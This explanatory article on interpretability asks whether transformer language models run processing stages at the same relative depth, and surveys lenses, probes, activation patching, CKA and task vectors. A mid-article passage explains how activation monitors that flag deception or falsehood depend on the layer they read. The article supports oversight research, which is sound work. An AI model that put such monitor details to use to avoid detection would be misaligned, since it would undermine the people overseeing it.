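# Do transformer language models run the same processing stages at the same relative depth?

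## Layers, relative depth and four versions of the claim

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It passes its input through a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while small research models have a dozen. Several lines of research suggest that a model identifies the task in its early layers, retrieves relevant facts in later ones and forms its output near the end of the stack. Some researchers propose that these stages take up similar fractions of the stack in every model, so that whatever happens a third of the way through a small model also happens a third of the way through a large one. Versions of this proposal differ greatly in strength, and stating them exactly requires knowing what a layer does.

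### What a layer does

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. This lookup is called the embedding. The model then keeps one vector at each token position, and each layer changes that vector by adding another vector to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

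A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it takes the vectors of that token and all earlier ones, weights each by a score that depends on the two tokens concerned, and adds the weighted mixture to the token's own vector (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*). The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector, often to four times its width, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result back and adds it to the stream. In most models the attention block runs before the MLP, but the Pythia family of research models runs the two in parallel.

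Write h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what the attention block and the MLP add there. Then, much as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where h(0) is the embedding. After the last layer, L, the model rescales h(L) and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

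Because each step is an addition, h(L) is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever layer 3 wrote is still a term of the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and some MLP neurons do this, perhaps because space in the stream is scarce. Since the vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, different layers can write in different directions without disturbing one another. A model may therefore compute something at layer 5 and not use it until layer 25, and a researcher looking for stages who detects it at layer 15 has not learned which layer computed it.

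Some recent models no longer keep one plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models of 43 and 61 layers whose residual stream is four vectors wide, with a learned matrix that mixes the four at each step. Each row and column of that matrix adds up to one, so the mixing moves information among the vectors without changing their total, which still grows by addition as in the older design. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, departs further from that design. It uses Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, as the equations in *Depth Memory* (2026) show. A layer near the top can then draw mostly on one near the bottom, so a layer's height in the stack becomes a poorer guide to its place in the computation. Researchers have mostly studied stages in models that have the plain sum, such as GPT-2, Pythia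 and Llama.

### What the design already guarantees

Part of the order needs no experiment to establish, because every working model begins with a representation of the token it has just received and ends with one of the token it is about to produce. The vector that enters the first layer encodes the current token and nothing about the rest of the text. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The unembedding acts directly on the vector that leaves the last layer, so that vector must already contain the information needed to produce the next token.

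The first layer may be even more tightly bound than this suggests. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) regards it more as an extension of the embedding than as a normal layer. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives information only about the current token. Some computations also need a minimum number of steps. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, appear only in models with at least two attention layers, because one head has to use the output of another in an earlier layer.

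The lowest layers of two models would therefore look like the input, and the highest like the output, even if the models had nothing else in common. Anthropic's 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relies on the same reasoning when it divides a model into three regions. The character of the first and last layers is known beforehand, and the open question concerns the long block between them. The transformer design does not determine how many layers a model needs to move away from its input, how early it settles on an output, or whether it identifies the task before recalling a fact.

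### Measuring relative depth

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, L, expressed as a percentage. The natural way to count is to call the embedding layer 0 and number the outputs of the following layers 1 to L. The widely used library documented in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* returns activations as a list of L + 1 entries with the embedding first. The last entry may not be the final layer's raw output, because some models normalise that vector before returning it. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a study of whether models encode the length of the answer still to come, also counts from 0 to L.

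Other papers, such as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, number the layers themselves from 0 to L − 1 and divide by L − 1, so the first layer sits at 0% and the last at 100%. In a model with 24 layers, a common size that includes GPT-2 Medium and two of the Pythia models, the sixteenth layer lies at 66.7% by the first method and 65.2% by the second, a small difference, while the first layer lies at 4.2% and 0%. The two methods differ by (L − i)/(L(L − 1)) for the i-th layer. This gap is one whole layer at the first layer and shrinks to zero at the last, so the choice of method matters most for claims about early stages.

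Bare layer numbers cause more confusion. "Layer 16" means the sixteenth layer if the embedding is layer 0, and the seventeenth if the first layer is layer 0. In the 24-layer model that is 66.7% or 70.8%. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) also counts every attention block and every MLP as a separate layer, which turns 24 layers into 48. This barely changes percentages, but it changes the meaning of any claim about a fixed number of layers.

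Relative depth also has limited precision. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) tested a detector at seven set fractions of depth in five models. The smallest model has only 16 layers, each covering more than six percentage points, so the 0.60 setting fell on layer 9, which is at 56%. Papers can also disagree on how many layers a model has. The same paper lists Qwen2.5-7B with 32 layers, while *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) lists it with 28. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* samples 25 evenly spaced layers and relabels them from 0 to 100. Neighbouring samples are therefore about four points apart, and the edges of its middle band, at roughly 38% and 92%, are no more exact than that. Between two models with around 30 layers, a difference of three or four points is one layer, and may only reflect how the layers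 were counted or rounded.

### Four claims

Here, a stage is a run of neighbouring layers that mainly carry out one function. The same-order claim holds that stages come in the same sequence in every model, but does not specify where each begins. Lad and colleagues propose a version with four stages. The model joins word fragments into words and names, builds up features of what they refer to, converts those features into candidate next tokens, and finally eliminates the poor candidates. A single competent model that performed two of these stages in reverse order would refute the claim. Overlap between stages would not, because Lad and colleagues allow for fuzzy boundaries and for more than one stage running at a time. That allowance is reasonable, but unless researchers decide in advance which measurement marks the start of a stage, they can always attribute an awkward result to fuzziness.

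Under the fixed-fraction claim, each stage also begins and ends at the same relative depth in every model. The best-known support comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025). Their paper, *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared which texts each layer represents as most alike in 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These similarities change from layer to layer in a progression that the models largely share, "stretched and squeezed" to fit each one. If the stretching is uneven, the stages could keep their order but fall at different relative depths in different models. In the paper's opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agree on seven of the ten texts closest to a given one. Those models have 32 and 42 layers, which puts the two layers at 31% and 48%. This pair may not be the best match available, but it illustrates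 how much relative depths could differ between models that share a progression. The fixed-fraction claim would be refuted if the relative depth of a stage boundary differed between models by clearly more than the width of a layer.

On the fixed-count claim, the first and last stages take roughly the same number of layers however deep the model is, and the middle takes up the rest. This might happen if reading the input and preparing the output required a set amount of processing, and deeper models used their extra layers for the processing in between. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives an example from a detector of hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as fact). In Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the typical best layer for one version of the detector was 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end, while its relative depth rose from 68% to 83%. The claim is false if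 the early and late stages lengthen in proportion to the model's depth.

Finally, there may be no common location, meaning that no rule about depth, whether in fractions or in layers, predicts where a given function will occur in a new model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), also on hallucinations, reports best layers ranging from 0% to 85% of depth across seven models, though it cautions that the 0% figure, which points to the embedding, may be an artefact. A rule fixed on one group of models would refute this claim if it predicted the right layers in another group better than a simple guess such as the middle layer.

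Some of these claims can be true together. Fixed fraction and fixed count each imply the same order. If the stages have no common location, both of those claims are false, but the stages could still occur in the same order in every model while beginning at unpredictable points.

### An example with 32 and 80 layers

Suppose that in a 32-layer model an early stage ends at layer 8 and the output stage begins at layer 26, so that the output stage takes up the last seven layers. The two numerical claims make these predictions for a model of 80 layers:

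| | 32-layer model | 80 layers, fixed fraction | 80 layers, fixed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage ends | layer 8 (25%) | layer 20 (25%) | layer 8 (10%) |
| Output stage begins | layer 26 (81%) | layer 65 (81%) | layer 74 (92.5%) |
| Layers in between | 17 | 44 | 65 |

The same-order claim predicts only that the early stage will come before the output stage. The two numerical claims both place layers 21 to 64 in the middle, but they differ on layers 9 to 20 and 65 to 73, a quarter of the model. This difference shrinks when the models being compared are closer in depth. In a 24-layer model, the early stage would end at layer 6 under fixed fraction and layer 8 under fixed count, and the output stage would begin between layers 19 and 20 under fixed fraction and at layer 18 under fixed count. Gaps that small are hard to tell from noise, and there is no gap between two models of equal depth,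 so only a comparison across very different depths can decide between the two claims.

A monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations to flag a property such as deception, and its builder has to choose which layer it reads. A monitor that worked at layer 24 of the 32-layer model would move to layer 60 of the larger model under fixed fraction. Under fixed count it would move to layer 72, still two layers short of the output stage. The choice of layer affects accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that the best layer for a truth detector was layer 16 of 24 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and layer 64 of 80 in the largest. Reading the best layer instead of the last one lowered the error rate by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest.

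### Depth and token position

Locating a computation in a model takes a token position as well as a depth, because every layer works at every position. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a model could gather facts about the tower at the word "Tower" in its lower layers, and an attention block much higher up could carry "Paris" from there to the final "of", where the prediction forms. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study by Francesco Ortu and colleagues that found this pattern when prompts contradicted facts a model had learned. In the early layers, the factual information sat mainly at the subject's position, and later layers brought the competing information together at the last position.

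In such a model, a researcher would place recall late if they measured only the last position and early if they measured the subject. Two studies that measure different tokens can therefore report different depths for the same function in the same model without contradicting each other. Wolfram and Schein take their activations from the last token alone, so their work shows a correspondence between layers only at that position.

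## How researchers find the layers where a function happens

Two studies can place the same function at different depths because they examine different token positions, or because they measure different things at the same position. Suppose that, in a 32-layer model, layer 5 identifies the country a sentence refers to, and an attention head in layer 25 uses the result to choose a city. One researcher might ask where the country is decodable, meaning that a simple rule can recover it from the residual stream. That could be every layer from 5 to 32, because what a layer adds usually persists. Another might ask where the country is in use, meaning that changing it there changes the city. That gives layers 5 to 24, because a change made after layer 25 has read its input can't affect the choice. A third might ask which layers are indispensable, meaning that the model fails without them. These could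 be layers 5 and 25 alone, or neither if other layers can do the same work.

The country is decodable from 16% to 100% of the model's depth, in use from 16% to 75%, and dependent on single layers at 16% and 78%. All three results are correct because the methods test different things. Lenses and linear probes measure what is decodable, activation patching measures what is in use, and deleting layers tests whether those layers are indispensable.

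### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the last one:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ))),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words for each layer, and a researcher can note the layer at which the eventual answer first comes near the top. The lens needs no training and costs one matrix multiplication per reading.

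Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the lens works only if layer ℓ already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. But only the last layers have to align with the unembedding, and earlier layers can rotate, amplify and mix the information. If "Paris" appears at layer 22, the model may have retrieved it there, or it may have retrieved it at layer 10 and converted it into output coordinates at layer 22. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the lens fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

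Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It gives each layer its own learned translation into output coordinates:

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

Training adjusts the matrix A(ℓ) and the vector b(ℓ), called the bias, until the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens a good predictor of the output, but it also trains the translation to use any correlation that improves the match. If something in an early vector merely correlates with the eventual answer, the readout will show that answer before the model has computed it.

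*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a question that requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to get from a description of a planet to Mars, and from Mars to its colour. Anthropic's own lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of depth onwards, so a researcher relying on it would have placed the answer too early and could have missed the intermediate step. Below that depth, the learned matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the bias, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens was predicting tokens that are likely in general, so its success at those depths doesn't show what the model had computed.

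### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Instead of learning to predict the output, it estimates what a vector at layer ℓ does to the output. Imagine adding a tiny amount of some direction to the vector at position t and letting the later layers run. The final vectors at t and at every later position t′ shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these shifts, and the lens uses its average over positions and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

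J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t,

Jacobian lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))).

So one fixed matrix stands in for all the layers above ℓ. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer rather than the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

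Averaging removes effects specific to a single text. If adding a direction at layer 10 tends to make "Paris" more likely somewhere later, across many unrelated prompts, the lens associates that direction with "Paris", even if the unembedding uses a different direction for the word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, explains why this differs from fitting a translation to data. A fitted translation picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept by the end of the network, including what later layers compute from it. A very small nudge does not set off that further processing, so the lens comes closer to showing what the vector contains at that moment.

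*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. On multi-step questions, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens assigned to the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction assigned by either of the other lenses. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The outside review attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured lead over the logit lens to its inclusion of later positions. For example, when a model reaches the name "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up soon, so only a readout that counts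 later words would be expected to show it.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model that anyone can download. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, or 62% of depth, and then body parts such as legs and claws at layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29, or 85% of depth.

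### Why the early layers look empty

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers in Anthropic's models, below the band the company calls the workspace. Anthropic's researchers leave open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect what is there. The answer matters for any claim about early stages, and later work suggests that the lens misses at least some of the content.

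Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when an averaged Jacobian is a good summary of the layers above. Call the vector at layer ℓ h, and let f(h) be the average final vector, over present and later positions, that follows from it. If h has a Gaussian distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where Cov denotes covariance. The right-hand side is the slope of the best straight-line fit from h to f(h), so in this case the lens is the best possible linear readout of the average future output. Real activations depart from this in two ways. They are not Gaussian, and the layers above do not compute a linear function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger the further a layer lay from the output. The lens is therefore least accurate in exactly the layers where it shows least.

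A variant described in *R-lens* reduces the error by changing how the derivatives pass back through the network. For example, it treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, so less error builds up across layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens showed it only by layer 14. For "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the name by layer 4 instead of layer 20. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions also hurt the answers more than removing the Jacobian lens directions, which makes it less likely that the early words play no part in producing the answer. The R-lens had no advantage in readouts in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

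So the measured onset can move from layer 14 to layer 2 with no change to the model. That 12-layer shift is far larger than the one-layer margin within which the fixed-fraction claim has to hold. A comparison between two models means little unless both are measured with the same lens, fitted in the same way.

Even a perfectly estimated Jacobian lens would miss some features. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, in open models, it favours directions whose effect grows from layer to layer and stays consistent across positions and texts. The lens is therefore likely to miss features that matter for one token and then disappear, as many that track grammar presumably do. It also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept without a one-token name may not show up at any depth.

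### The Eiffel Tower prompt in four models

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation of Anthropic's experiments that ran on a single laptop, lets readers compare the logit and Jacobian lenses on one prompt across several open models. The prompt is an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, so the right next word is "Paris". A model could answer in two steps, first identifying the country as France and then recalling France's capital. At each layer, the program recorded the rank of "Paris" among all the tokens in the vocabulary, with the top token at rank 0.

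| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" highly | Logit lens first does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 28 | layers 7–13, rank 2–4 (from about 25%) | about layer 22 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | layers 8–10, rank 11–61 (from about 29%) | about layer 22 (79%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | layers 7–8, rank about 89 (from about 27%) | about layer 18 (69%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | layer 25, rank 0 (60%) | layer 31 (74%) |

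Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, according to *jspace-lenses*, a collection of ready-made lens files. In its middle layers, the logit lens ranked the correct answer, "Paris", between 50,000th and 120,000th. The logit lens would place the answer in the last third of every model, while the Jacobian lens would place it about a quarter of the way up in three of them.

The table applies a stricter standard to Gemma-2-9B, which makes its 60% look like an exception. Its row gives the layer where "Paris" ranked first, while the other rows give the layers where "Paris" ranked in the top hundred. By the top-hundred standard, *JLence* reports that the Jacobian lens led the logit lens by 12 to 26 layers. A lead of 26 layers hardly fits any model but Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers and where the logit lens had reached "Paris" by layer 31. The Jacobian lens must then have had "Paris" in its top hundred by about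 layer 5, or 12% of depth. The same lens, prompt and model therefore give an onset of 12% or 60%, depending on how high the word has to rank. The early top-hundred ranking may also be partly noise, since *JLence* averaged over few texts to save time and warns that this blurs the shallow layers.

Because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a model that linked the tower only with its city would answer this prompt correctly without using France as an intermediate step. The readouts do not show which route the models took. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" came first at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose, but in Gemma-2-9B the two appeared together from layer 25. The sushi prompt would have the same problem, since sushi is also associated with Tokyo. A question like the one about Mars separates the steps more cleanly because its description and final answer have little to do with each other.

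### A failed replication on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, found that the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On 60 new prompts, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the model's actual next token thousands of places down in early layers, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 50. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens ranked the token lower than the logit lens did at 22 of 23 layers, and one place higher at the remaining layer.

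Most of this is less damaging to Anthropic's Jacobian lens than it sounds, because the lens also came last at predicting the next token in Anthropic's own comparison. The replication's results for words one to five places ahead are harder to dismiss, because the Jacobian lens should do better there. In GPT-2 small, it gave those words thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. But the replication did not test for unspoken intermediate concepts, which the Jacobian lens is designed to find, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The replication was also a beginner's project on two old models from one family.

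Other small tests gave mixed results. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six test sets in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, more than twice the size of GPT-2 Medium. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own. The logit lens did as well as or better than the Jacobian lens in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B the Jacobian lens's top word matched 11% of the time and the logit lens's 3%. Each result is weak evidence alone, but together they suggest that the Jacobian lens becomes more useful as models grow, though not at any definite size. This complicates research on depth, because if the lens detects concepts later in small models only because it works less well there, stages will seem to move as models grow even if they haven't.

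### Linear probes

All three lenses are limited to words in the vocabulary. A linear probe can look for any property for which a researcher has labelled examples, such as whether a statement is true. For each layer, the researcher records the vectors that the examples produce and fits

p = σ(w·h(ℓ) + b),

where w is a vector of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting, plotted layer by layer, gives a curve from which to take an onset, a peak and an end, although the peak is unreliable when neighbouring layers score almost the same.

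High probe accuracy shows that the property is linearly decodable at that layer, not that later layers use it. A probe can also compute part of the answer itself. *R-lens* trained probes to tell ten famous athletes apart and used the earliest layer with at least 99% accuracy as a rough limit on how early any lens could be expected to name a concept. The probes usually reached this level at earlier layers than the lenses did. But a probe can tell ten athletes apart by their names alone, which are in the input, so it can succeed before the model has retrieved anything about them.

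Sometimes probe accuracy is almost the same at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports accuracy of at least 0.999 at every layer of two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, so probes alone gave no reason to prefer one depth over another. Yet the layers were not causally equivalent. Changing the activations along a single direction at one central layer of Chameleon-7B had the intended effect on the model's behaviour, but changing them along one or several directions in the part of BAGEL that processes input did not.

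To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, a researcher can delete the probe's direction and see whether behaviour changes. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), which studies a vision model, gives the formula

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length one. The new vector h′ equals h except that it has no component along ŵ. Because any deletion may do some harm, the study repeats the procedure with ten random directions and compares the damage.

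*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applied this kind of test to small transformers that had learned to close brackets in the right order. Probes could decode how deeply nested each bracket was, but deleting that information did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder test sequences. The models depended on the identity of the last bracket still open, which an attention block in layer 1 retrieved directly. Further interventions showed that this block also made some use of the decodable directions, so a model can use information without needing it.

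The vector w can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features and compared those a probe used with those the model used. Deleting features that both used flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number that only the probe used. Deleting the probe-only features disrupted the probe but left the model's behaviour unchanged.

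### Activation patching

Activation patching puts information from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its vectors, then run it on the same prompt with the Colosseum in place of the tower. At one layer and one position in the second run, the saved vector replaces the current one, and the remaining layers carry on from there. Let s be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" at the output. Then

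recovery = (s(patched) − s(Colosseum)) / (s(Eiffel) − s(Colosseum)).

A recovery of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the first run's preference for "Paris". Researchers repeat the replacement at every layer and position to map where the difference between the two prompts matters.

Recovery in such a map can be high even at layers that don't look up the fact. If the patch covers the vectors at every position, recovery is 1 at any layer of an ordinary transformer, because the later layers compute only from those vectors. If it covers only the landmark's name, recovery can be high from the first layer, before the model has retrieved any fact about the tower, because the patched vector identifies the landmark. The curve shows when that position stops affecting the answer, which is roughly when attention has copied the information to other positions. To find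 the layer that looks up the fact, a researcher has to patch something narrower, such as the contribution m(ℓ) of a single MLP.

Patching and probing can place the same function at different depths. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the positions that contained objects changed the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count easily at those same positions, but patching them had little effect because the answer by then depended on a separate summary position. Patching that summary position flipped the prediction only in the final layers.

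*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how language models handle grammar, found that pushing activations along a probe's direction did not change the models' behaviour at any strength tried. Patching in the whole vector from another sentence did change it, but only at particular layers. These effects differed between the base models and their instruction-tuned versions, so patching results from one version may not hold for another.

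Probing and patching sometimes agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 1,034 pairs of prompts that differed in gender-associated phrasing. In a model with 28 layers, the probe peaked at layer 5, and patching changed the output most at layers 0 to 7. But the change, measured by KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are), fell only from about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22. The results support an early peak, but not a sharp boundary where an early stage ends.

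### Comparing whole layers with CKA

The methods so far follow one piece of information at a time. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two layers arrange an entire set of items, and the two layers need not share a coordinate system. A researcher takes each layer's vectors for the same items, subtracts the layer's average vector, and makes a table of the dot products between every pair of items. Calling the two tables K and M,

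CKA = Σ K(i,j) M(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² × Σ M(i,j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose we compare one-dimensional layers using only the words "cat", "dog" and "car". An early layer that groups words by spelling might put "cat" and "car" at 1 and "dog" at −2. A middle layer that groups them by meaning might put "cat" and "dog" at 1 and "car" at −2. The CKA score between these layers is 0.25. If a third layer puts "cat" and "dog" at −3 and "car" at 6, its score with the middle layer is 1, because it has the same arrangement, flipped and enlarged.

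Researchers can score how similar each pair of layers is and plot the scores as a square map. A run of similar layers appears as a bright block, which they can treat as a candidate stage. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to the vocabulary at each layer, not the activations that texts produce, so any fault in the lens also affects the map. The paper sampled only some of the layers, which makes the edges of the blocks look sharper than they are.

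CKA ignores rotation and overall size, but stretching one dimension more than the others changes the score. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, the final normalisation step multiplies each dimension by a learned number, and these multipliers shrink some dimensions about 30 times more than others. An informal analysis first computed the map without the multipliers, and a few dimensions with little influence on the output dominated the scores. Including the multipliers, or dropping eight dimensions, restored the familiar pattern of an early block, a long middle block and a very short late one, with the first boundary at layer 25.

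Even then, the early block was misleading. The strongest early directions mostly spread tiny amounts of probability over a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the test texts. Early layers resembled one another because they shared this diffuse effect, and the analyst concluded that the similarity came from measuring influence in the wrong way. A bright early block on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the early layers share a function. This is one person's work on one model, which the analyst describes as unfinished, and it does not cast doubt on the change at layer 25.

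The number of bands also depends on the lens. For Qwen3.6-27B, *R-lens* reports four or five bands in the map made with the Jacobian lens and two or three in the map made with the R-lens.

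## Where models work out which task they are doing

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually continue with "Yellow", although the prompt never mentions colour. To do this, it has to represent the operation that the examples share, which is task inference, and then apply it to corn, which is execution. An instruction such as "name the colour of this food" also requires task inference, but it states the operation directly. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Most evidence about the depth at which task inference happens comes from studies of in-context learning.

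### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the lower layers compress the examples into one vector at the last token (here the final arrow), and that the upper layers apply this vector to the query. An ordinary run can't test the idea. The lower layers can read the query, so the vector might already contain part of the answer, and the upper layers can look back at the examples, so they might not need the vector. The researchers therefore used two runs:

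1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the vector at the last arrow after layer ℓ.
2. They ran it on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replaced the vector at the arrow after layer ℓ with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and checked the answer.
4. They repeated this for different values of ℓ and kept the layer with the highest accuracy.

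The saved vector, called a task vector, contains nothing about corn, and the second run contains no examples. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

Another test gave the model examples of one task and the vector from a different task. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. With past-tense examples and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector therefore largely overrides the examples, even when the upper layers still have access to them.

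Hendel and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at "a similar intermediate layer" in all the models, despite their different layer counts, but they do not list the layers. The result favours the fixed-count claim if "similar" means a similar layer number, and the fixed-fraction claim if it means a similar relative depth. Their three LLaMA models have 32, 40 and 60 layers, so layer 14, for instance, is 44% of the way up the smallest model and 23% of the way up the largest.

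### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. For each task, they ran the model on prompts with examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is

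effect = average of [P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)],

taken over all tasks and prompts. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, the ten highest-scoring heads lay mostly in the early-middle layers. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. Adding it to a query without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the equivalent vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

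The researchers chose where to add the vector by dividing each model's layer count by three, which gave layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The similar relative depths are therefore not strong evidence for a fixed fraction. The results show that adding the vector about a third of the way up works in models of very different depth, but not whether that is the best place. When the researchers tried other layers, the vectors worked well in the early and middle layers and lost most of their effect in the late ones.

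### Insertion is not inference

The layer where an inserted vector works may not be the layer where a model normally infers the task. A function vector is the same wherever it is added, so plotting its effect by layer shows only which layers leave enough of the network to use it. Task vectors are somewhat more informative, because each is inserted at the layer it came from. An early one that fails was probably taken before the last token had gathered the task from the examples, while a late one that fails probably leaves too few layers to apply the task. The layer where task vectors work best depends on both limits.

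Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence for this objection in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They trained a vector to make the right answers more likely when added to a query without examples, rather than extracting it from a run with examples. Added at layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, such a vector gave 92.9% accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model could not yet have inferred the task in the usual way, because it had no examples and had barely begun processing the prompt.

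The trained vectors also retained some accuracy at late layers, where extracted ones fail. Yang and colleagues conclude that there may be no critical depth beyond which a model cannot use a task vector. They found that later layers mostly rotate a vector inserted early towards words relevant to the task, but mostly enlarge one inserted late. Training can point a late vector directly at those words, whereas an extracted vector may still need the rotation. The drop in accuracy at late layers is therefore partly due to the extracted vector's format. A trained vector that succeeds at a late layer may do little more than push the model towards plausible answers.

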